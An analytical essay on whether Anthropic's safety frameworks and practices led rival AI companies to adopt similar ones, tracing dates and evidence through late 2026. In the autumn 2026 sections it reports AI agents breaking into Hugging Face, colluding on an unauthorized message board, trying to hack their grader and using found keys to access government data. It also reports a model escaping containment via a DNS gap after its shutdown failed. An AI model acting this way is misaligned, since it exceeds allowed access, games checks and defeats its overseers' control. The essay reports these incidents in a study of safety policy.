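Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023, and wanted other companies to copy it. Anthropic still says that rules for managing AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, on December 18, 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework eight months after the RSP, on May 17, 2024. Anthropic counted this as a success when it announced version 3 of the RSP in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that both companies had followed "within a few months".

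Both frameworks use if-then rules like the RSP's, but OpenAI developed its own version. It rated each model from low to critical on four kinds of danger, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI couldn't release a model still rated above medium after safeguards, or further develop one still rated critical.

OpenAI certainly knew about the RSP. In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published it, OpenAI said it was writing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It explained that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can jump without a large increase in scale. OpenAI didn't quite credit Anthropic, but its explanation suggests it had read the RSP.

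Rivals could have got the idea elsewhere, though. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR says that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first company tried it out that September. METR had also tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release, so OpenAI could hear about METR's ideas directly. And in May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere had proposed that companies test for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide what to train and release.

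The British government also prompted rivals to publish safety policies. Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked the leading companies to publish their policies on nine topics, the first being "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI issued its October statement in response. Google DeepMind later used the British phrase in describing the background to its own framework, which it published four days before the next summit, in Seoul.

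Amodei says the RSP's influence spread through people inside rival companies, who used it to argue for something similar. As Anthropic's CEO, he is well placed to hear about such cases, but he also has an interest in reporting them. Williams and Freund, who don't work for Anthropic, also say many companies modeled their frameworks on the RSP, though they don't quote anyone at those companies.

Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI to publish its framework sooner and make it more like the RSP. METR needed a company to show that its idea was workable, and companies find it harder to call a policy impractical once a competitor has adopted it. But with METR promoting the idea and governments asking for policies, OpenAI would quite likely have published a framework in 2024 anyway. The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind, because other causes had more time to act and a summit was days away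 when it published.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set. The second promise was close to Anthropic's original one, and it is in tension with the company's decision to drop that original promise in 2026.

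Meta published its Frontier AI Framework a week before the Paris summit, and Amazon, Microsoft and others published theirs in the days before it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft as the summit opened. They all published in the same fortnight because they were meeting a deadline. The first RSP was nearly a year and a half old by then, so it's hard to believe that Anthropic's example suddenly persuaded all of them at once.

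Anthropic may still have influenced Meta and xAI indirectly, by giving the governments a template for the Seoul commitments. If so, it deserves some of the credit for those commitments, along with METR, OpenAI and the British and South Korean officials who got the companies to sign. That would support Amodei's claim that voluntary practices make official rules easier to write, but not his claim about market-like forces, since Meta and xAI seem to have acted because they had promised governments they would.

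*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running list of company frameworks, shows that six of the twenty signatories had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung had published something, but not a framework for severe risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. So by mid-2026 the leading Chinese developers had not publicly adopted the practice that rivals copied most widely.

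Laws gave companies another reason to publish safety frameworks. The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice calls for developers of the most capable models to have one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating their own framework. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code in the summer of 2025 and issued its final framework a few weeks later.

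METR also made the frameworks more alike by writing templates. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a fill-in-the-blanks policy, based mainly on the EU code, that any developer may use. A company that starts from it will produce a document resembling the RSP even if nobody there has read the RSP.

### How much the rivals adopted

METR compared twelve safety frameworks in December 2025. All twelve included safeguards for released models and some form of oversight, and eleven included security measures against theft of the trained model. Only nine defined thresholds for dangerous abilities, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven included steps meant to make tests reveal everything a model can do. These figures count whether a framework contains each element, so a vague promise counts as much as a precise one.

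*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how thorough the same twelve companies' safety frameworks are. The researchers, from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

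These scores predate version 3 of the RSP, and they measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct. A young industry was also bound to score badly by the standards of a nuclear plant. A more useful figure for judging the race to the top is 54%, the score Stelling and colleagues calculated for a hypothetical framework that matches the best company on each criterion. That is three times the median.

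If good practices spread easily, the typical company would score much closer to 54%. The gap was largest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies also have the least excuse in governance, since banks and airlines worked out long ago how to run audits and appoint risk officers. Anthropic could have copied more too, since it scored 20 points below what companies had already shown to be possible.

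The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, for 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. The institute also published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it isn't a neutral judge of companies that didn't pause, but it has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

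| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues (2025) | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | 21% | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D |

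Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- overall in the summer, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The winter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind nearly caught up with Anthropic for a while. In the Future of Life Institute's first index, in December 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or worse, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post about the index. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were close behind Anthropic. The race to the top could explain this, but so could changes to the index's indicators and new laws that gave companies more reason to put their safety practices in writing.

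After that, the rivals stopped catching up. The average score of the seven rivals graded in both later rounds fell from 1.40 to 1.21, while Anthropic's hardly changed. Two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, may explain part of the fall. xAI and DeepSeek account for about four-fifths of it, and only Meta improved. So if Anthropic was leading any rivals to improve in early 2026, they probably weren't the ones that most needed to.

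xAI also shows how little a framework can mean. Its February 2025 draft set numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and that xAI left them out of the final version in August. The company had also promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. In other places it changed "would" to "may", and it dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards.

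Even the better frameworks contain little on loss of control, the danger that worries MIRI most. The median score for measures against it was 6%, the lowest for any kind of safeguard, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave no company better than a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks. One of them called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", and Anthropic has no solution that rivals could adopt.

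### Permission to relax

Several companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. Anthropic was the first to have such a clause, and broadened it in October 2024. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic promised that if it used the broader clause, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, under which it may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. In September 2025, Google DeepMind began to accept, as a reason for releasing a model, that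 it adds only a small amount of risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's critical threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model as dangerous as one already on the market might not meet it.

The dates are consistent with Anthropic having influenced its rivals' clauses, and the rivals had certainly read its policy. But none of them credits Anthropic for the idea, and competition explains the clauses at least as well, since no company wants to lose customers to one with fewer safeguards. The case for influence is about as weak here as it is for Meta's and xAI's frameworks. Crediting Anthropic for the spread of frameworks because of dates alone would also mean blaming it for the spread of these clauses.

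The clauses could gradually raise the risk even if everybody follows them honestly. Suppose that each company will release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the danger that already exists. Each release then becomes part of the background for the next one. After ten releases, the danger would be

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times

what it was at the start, although nobody ever added more than 5%.

One of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their clauses the year before, so the retreat can't have caused those additions, but it may have made it easier for the two companies to keep the clauses or go further. Three rivals, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or voided their promises to pause by the summer. With Anthropic, they make up four of the five companies that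 Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier. The fifth is xAI, and METR's comparison didn't list it among the companies that said when they would halt development.

The institute raised its grade for Anthropic's framework from C+ to B- between the two rounds, even though Anthropic had since dropped its pause promise. The experts liked its detailed thresholds and outside reviews. A rival could reasonably conclude from those grades that it would lose little by dropping a pause promise too, as long as it published more.

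The same thing could happen with security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 forum post, compared companies' plans to protect future models from theft. Google DeepMind planned to reach at most the second-highest of RAND's five security levels, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a stricter standard later, and xAI had said nothing about future security. The post predicted that companies would probably abandon the expensive plans, which their policies allowed them to do. A few months later, Anthropic turned its own commitment to RAND's second-highest level into a recommendation for the industry.

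### Biological safeguards

The ASL-3 safeguards Anthropic switched on in May 2025 include classifiers, which are smaller models that monitor conversations and block attempts to get help with biological weapons. Anthropic says in its version 3 announcement that some other companies have since added classifiers "in a similar vein", but it doesn't name them.

OpenAI is the obvious candidate for a rival that followed Anthropic, but the timing doesn't settle whether it did. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI added stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had already put a monitor for biological and chemical questions on its o3 model in April, before Anthropic's May release. It could still have drawn on Anthropic's research on such classifiers,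 which was published early in the year.

OpenAI also had its own evidence that it needed to act. In its report on deep research, a model released in February 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its framework required stronger safeguards once that happened. The evidence for a direct effect of ASL-3 is weak, but Anthropic may have had some influence through the RSP two years earlier, because OpenAI might have reacted more slowly without a framework.

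Rivals also seem to have copied the blocking more readily than the research behind it. The best way to measure how much a model helps an amateur is an uplift trial, which compares people with the model to people without it. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies, including Anthropic, had run such a trial on the flagship models it assessed. Anthropic had run them on earlier models.

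### Models that are good at hacking

Anthropic's delay of the Mythos models, which Constantin puts at four months, is a good test of the race to the top because Anthropic lost much of its lead by waiting. If rivals copied such a demanding safeguard, they would probably copy less demanding ones too.

OpenAI restricted access to its strongest hacking models, but it didn't simply follow Anthropic. In early February 2026, before Anthropic had a Mythos model to hold back, OpenAI started a program it had announced in December, which gave vetted security workers fuller access to hacking abilities than the public got. The two companies seem to have decided on restrictions separately, after seeing similar results in their own tests.

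Later in the year, the government became the main cause of limited releases. In June, the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded relative of Mythos, within days of its release, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A company that limits a release because the government asked it to isn't taking part in a race to the top. However, Anthropic's published evidence about what Mythos could do may have alarmed officials. If so, Anthropic influenced them through public analysis of risk, one of the channels Amodei describes.

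### Risk reports

Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead. They hoped rivals would adopt both the reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

The other companies have accepted some outside assessment. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as Anthropic, on pilot assessments of frontier risk. But this was METR's project, so it is poor evidence that the others were copying Anthropic. Officials in California and the EU will also receive reports on catastrophic risk that cover some of the same topics, though the public won't see most of them.

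Anthropic gave critics more to examine than its rivals did. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. By August 2026, Anthropic had no clear example of a company that had followed it, though six months is a short time for rivals to do so.

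### Interpretability

Interpretability research provides the best evidence of influence, because researchers cite the work they build on. In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers published results from sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Ideally, each pattern matches something a person can recognize, such as a place or a grammatical form. In May 2024, they showed that the method worked on a commercial version of Claude. OpenAI published large sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 in June, and Google DeepMind released hundreds for its open Gemma models in July. Both companies cited Anthropic's work.

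This case passes all four tests reasonably well. No law required companies to use the method. Another group published a similar one a few weeks before Anthropic did, so rivals might have found it without Anthropic, but Anthropic's papers made the method famous and showed that it worked at scale.

The influence went in both directions. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, developed much of the approach at Google and OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its tests of sparse autoencoders, a technique on which Anthropic had published research. The results were disappointing on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests, and the team gave the technique lower priority.

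It is harder to say how much safer interpretability has made anyone. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts objected to companies relying mainly on it because "detection is not prevention". A company could find a problem in its model and release the model anyway. Anthropic also gives up little by publishing a method that rivals can use without sacrificing anything, so the method's spread doesn't show that the race to the top can get companies to adopt practices that require sacrifices.

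### Written principles

Anthropic described constitutional AI in December 2022 and published the principles it used for Claude in May 2023. A year later, OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was training some models to reason about the text of its safety rules before answering, which resembles constitutional AI.

This may not be copying, because Google DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with 23 written rules in September 2022, before Anthropic's paper came out. OpenAI also had another reason to publish, since people kept accusing ChatGPT of political bias and wanted to know its rules. Anthropic may also have learned from OpenAI. Its first constitution was a fairly short list of principles. The much longer one it published in January 2026 explains how Claude should weigh competing demands and covers many of the same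 subjects as OpenAI's Model Spec.

Published principles help outsiders only if the company trains on them. Anthropic used to allow itself 90 days to update its public constitution after a relevant internal change. In July 2026, it replaced this with a promise that the public constitution would match the version most recently used in training. A rival could go further by letting an auditor confirm that its published principles match the ones it trains on.

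### The Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it wouldn't drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If rivals had also refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept the bans or do without the best models. Instead, within hours of the Pentagon calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026), a summary based on Axios's reporting, says the deal left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

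OpenAI disputed that description. Sam Altman had said he shared Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI said its contract ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract also allowed all lawful uses, the standard Anthropic had rejected, so the strength of these limits depended largely on what the law already prohibited. After several days of criticism, Altman admitted the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance.

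OpenAI copied some of Anthropic's limits, but not its refusal. There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI. OpenAI acted after Anthropic, Altman referred to Anthropic's limits, and it's hard to think of another reason for OpenAI to rewrite a new contract that week. Employees at OpenAI and Google also publicly supported Anthropic, and customers pushed its app to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal.

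This is roughly the mechanism that Amodei describes, with recruits, customers and reporters all pressing OpenAI in the same direction. They got OpenAI to change some wording in its Pentagon contract, but not to give the contract up. By taking the contract, OpenAI also made refusal less effective, since the Pentagon still got a frontier model.

The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military work. xAI promised to deploy its systems for the military "without ideological constraints".

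Anthropic's limits are also narrower than they may sound. A rival could adopt both bans and still sell AI for choosing targets. The institute's experts criticized Anthropic for a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. When reporters asked about the company's possible role, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that such use wouldn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

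### What Anthropic copied, and what nobody else did

If companies compete on safety, Anthropic should also adopt good ideas from others, and it has adopted some. Besides METR's idea for the RSP, it took up the practice of publishing a long report on each new model's risks. Google researchers had proposed short "model cards" in 2019, and OpenAI had released a detailed "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023.

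OpenAI was also the first of these companies to publish its full whistleblowing policy, in 2024, after reporters revealed that it had pressed departing employees to sign strict non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic published its own policy later. The scandal evidently led Anthropic to improve its employment agreements too. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and it dropped them. That October, it added a promise to the RSP not to use such clauses to silence safety concerns.

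Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent of that promise in any of the other eleven frameworks. No other company had a close match for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or for the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an extra check outside the board. Anthropic announced both in September 2023, which gave rivals about two years to copy them.

OpenAI may simply prefer its own arrangements. Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence and advises management, scored 90% on the criterion for advisory committees, where Anthropic scored 10%. The board committee that can reverse management's safety decisions also scored 90%, compared with 25% for Anthropic's board. Neither company had adopted the other's best idea. (The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the advisory group, so that idea could use some work too.)

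Executives may also have a self-interested reason to adopt a published technique but not an independent trust. The technique gives them a better product, while the trust could one day replace the directors who appointed them. Job candidates and customers rarely ask about governance. If that explains why nobody has copied the trust, more time won't help much, and rivals will accept stronger oversight only when a law or a frightened board forces them to.

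### Practices, dates and evidence

A case is "strong" if it passes the four tests well, "moderate" if Anthropic probably made some difference but other causes were also important, and "weak" if other causes explain the change at least as well. "None" means no rival is known to have adopted the practice in the period covered.

| Practice | Anthropic's date | Rivals' dates | Evidence for Anthropic's influence |
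|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta and xAI (draft), February 2025 | Moderate for OpenAI; weak to moderate for Google DeepMind; weak for Meta and xAI, except through the Seoul commitments |
| Right to relax safeguards if rivals are less careful | September 2023 (emergencies only); October 2024 (broader) | OpenAI, April 2025; Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weak |
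| Stronger biological safeguards | Early 2025 (research); May 2025 (ASL-3) | OpenAI, April 2025 (first monitor) and July 2025 (stronger safeguards) | Weak |
| Restricted access to models with strong hacking skills | Late February to June 2026 | OpenAI, early February 2026 (vetted users) and summer 2026 (government restrictions) | Weak |
| Risk Reports | February 2026 | No structured equivalent as of March 2026 | None |
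| Sparse autoencoders for interpretability | October 2023 | OpenAI, June 2024; Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Strong |
| Written principles for model behavior | December 2022 (method); May 2023 (Claude's principles) | Google DeepMind, September 2022 (Sparrow); OpenAI, May 2024 | Weak to moderate for OpenAI |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | February 2026 | OpenAI signed a deal within hours | None |
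| Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in Pentagon contracts | Before February 2026 | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Strong for the wording |
| Responsible Scaling Officer and independent trust | September 2023 | No close equivalent in rivals' 2025 frameworks | None |
| Promise not to silence safety concerns with non-disparagement agreements | October 2024 | No equivalent in rivals' 2025 frameworks | None |

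## What did the calls to slow down in autumn 2026 change?

Rivals had years to copy Anthropic's earlier practices, and so much else happened in that time that it is hard to tell what influenced them. The events of autumn 2026 are a more direct test of the strategy. On September 12, Dario Amodei announced a safety practice that Anthropic would adopt on its own, called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same, and asked the industry to slow down. Several rivals agreed with him within hours. If the race to the top works, they should then have done something they wouldn't have done otherwise.

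### The three-step plan

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was playing a growing part in building its successors, which had sped up progress since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating on an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Amodei noted that agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and had tried to hack the system that graded them.

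His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company admits a team of them on a lasting basis. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of both finished models and the training process.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
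3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Evaluators also matter for the other two steps, because a promise to slow down means little if outsiders can't see whether the company has slowed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' power, since a bank supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank, while an evaluator at Anthropic can only report what they find.

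The idea of pacing came from the July petition, in which employees of frontier companies asked for tools to make a slowdown possible. Amodei adopted their phrase "pacing the frontier" but asked companies to begin before all the tools existed. OpenAI had helped word the petition, so its support for pacing in September wasn't a sudden change of position.

### What the other executives agreed to

Most of the public replies came within a few days. Huamani collected them on September 16:

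| Executive | What they accepted | What they left open or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slower progress than would otherwise be possible, despite "significant costs" | How much slower; he said progress would still be rapid |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right"; rivals could spend a week or two testing each other's new models | How much xAI would slow down; he doubted that most officials could judge whether a model was fit for release |
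| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's plan | The details, which he said "need working through" |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators | Control by "a handful of entities" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company's duty to train its own models safely | A coordinated slowdown |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Companies pacing themselves until a product is ready | New laws or regulations |

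None of them said how much they would slow down or for how long. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that weekend that it was unclear how far the companies would go.

Those who agreed with Amodei also had different institutions in mind. Hassabis had earlier proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, modeled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Musk wanted competitors to check one another, because they understand the technology and have a reason to keep each other honest. Competitors also have a reason to find fault with a rival's best product. OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements and was willing to work with other labs with or without the government. These ideas can be combined, but the companies can't follow a common standard until somebody chooses one.

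Zuckerberg has a more fundamental objection, that every lab already has the incentive to move at a safe pace and can do so by itself. If he is right, the employees who signed the July petition were wrong about competitive pressure, and the labs don't need to coordinate. Huang said much the same about market forces, though he sells chips to all of these companies and would probably sell fewer if AI development slowed.

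The executives who agreed with Amodei faced pressure from the public as well as from his example. The Times of Israel noted that he was writing a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The public was suddenly paying attention to the danger, so an executive had good reason to sound concerned, whatever Anthropic did.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI and Anthropic backed their words with some actions and proposals:

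- August 18: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and keeps its largest planned run of this kind on hold.
- September 12: Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators. By September 16, OpenAI has done so too.
- About September 25: OpenAI suspends the training of its most capable models.
- September 28: OpenAI says it is holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.
- November 22: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits for the whole industry.
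- November 30: Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, has delayed training its next model, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Did Anthropic cause OpenAI's pause?

OpenAI stopped training less than two weeks after Altman had endorsed a slower pace, but it had a reason besides his endorsement. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, an internal research model was working on a question in a restricted environment when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. The model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a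 half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It also abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one from scratch. About three days after the suspension, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

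The order of events is also evidence against Anthropic's influence, because OpenAI was already moving toward a slowdown before Amodei's essay. Its August pause came more than three weeks earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to tests suggesting that an upcoming model might have "critical" hacking abilities. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that on September 6, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI labs to slow down voluntarily.

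OpenAI's responses to two incidents hint that something changed between them. In July its agents broke into another company, and a month later OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training. In September a model consulted a chatbot without permission, which is much less serious, yet within about a week OpenAI had suspended nearly everything to do with its best models. Altman would have found it awkward to carry on so soon after praising caution. But OpenAI had also just had to admit to several other incidents, including agents using keys they had found online to access Census Bureau data, and the Senate was investigating the company. Those pressures explain the stronger reaction at least as well, so the evidence that Anthropic caused the pause is weak.

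The evidence of influence is stronger for embedded evaluators. OpenAI committed to them within four days of Amodei's detailed public proposal, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But OpenAI had already shared a lot of data with METR for the August investigation, so the commitment was a small step. I'd call the evidence moderate, and it applies only to the promise. Whether OpenAI has copied the practice depends on what its evaluators can see and publish.

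OpenAI may also have influenced Anthropic. OpenAI had stopped some of its training twice before Anthropic delayed any in November, and a company that delays falls less far behind when its main rival has just lost time too.

### A shared limit

Pachocki's November proposal was OpenAI's own idea of how to pace the industry. Developers would agree on common limits for their models and promise not to exceed them until they reached definite milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits could depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

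perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the four pieces of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A model that always gave equal probability to four possible continuations would have the same perplexity. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for every company's models.

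Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and evaluators can make cheating harder by keeping the test text secret. But it mainly tracks progress in pretraining. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August, can make a model much better at hacking or long research projects without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Perhaps for this reason, Pachocki proposed using other measures as well.

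凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, but did say that AI might begin to accelerate its own development as early as 2027. The proposal came just after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, as Washington was preparing for a new fight over AI rules, so OpenAI also had a political reason to suggest limits it could accept.

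On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In principle this is stricter than a waiting period, because a limit stays in force until the safeguards exist, while a waiting period ends on a fixed date regardless. But OpenAI's limits need everyone's agreement, and Anthropic could start its waiting period alone.

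### Anthropic's November measures

Under its waiting period, Anthropic may not use any new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" to improve later models until 14 days after training. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment. For legislation, he proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.

The rule limits how fast recursive self-improvement can go. If each model has to wait 14 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year, and a 90-day wait would allow only four. The 14-day wait hardly matters while each generation takes half a year, but it would add a third to a generation that took six weeks. During the wait, Anthropic can still sell the new model, use it for safety research, and develop the next one with the help of older models.

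Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage, which says that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

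A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would blow the whistle on a fake delay. Embedded evaluators could determine whether the delay was real if they looked at Anthropic's earlier training schedule and were free to report what they found.

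If the delay is genuine, it partly carries out the limited pause Geoffrey Irving recommended in early November. As a third commenter pointed out, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. But Irving wanted the company to stop training frontier models altogether, and Anthropic has only postponed the first stage of training for one model.

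### How much time would these measures buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated this with its model of AI progress. Lifland gives the effects on two milestones. The first is when AI can do AI research as well as the best humans and fully automates it, and the second is when AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
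| 14-day waiting period | In force throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks for the first milestone and 4 weeks for the second |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months for the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months for the second |

These figures are medians of very wide distributions, so the exact numbers are only rough. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly low. He calls the assumptions about the longer waiting period generous, and I agree. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law by January, and Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a real law would probably gain less time.

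The six-week delay has a tiny effect because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods and existing models in the meantime. The training run then starts with better methods, which makes up most of the lost time. The waiting period has a larger effect because it slows down the research itself, and does so again with each new model. Amodei called the pretraining delay "very substantial" and the waiting period a "first small step", but in Lifland's model the waiting period matters more.

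If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model's weights harder to steal, the public still benefits, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. But the estimate suggests that Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of its lead.

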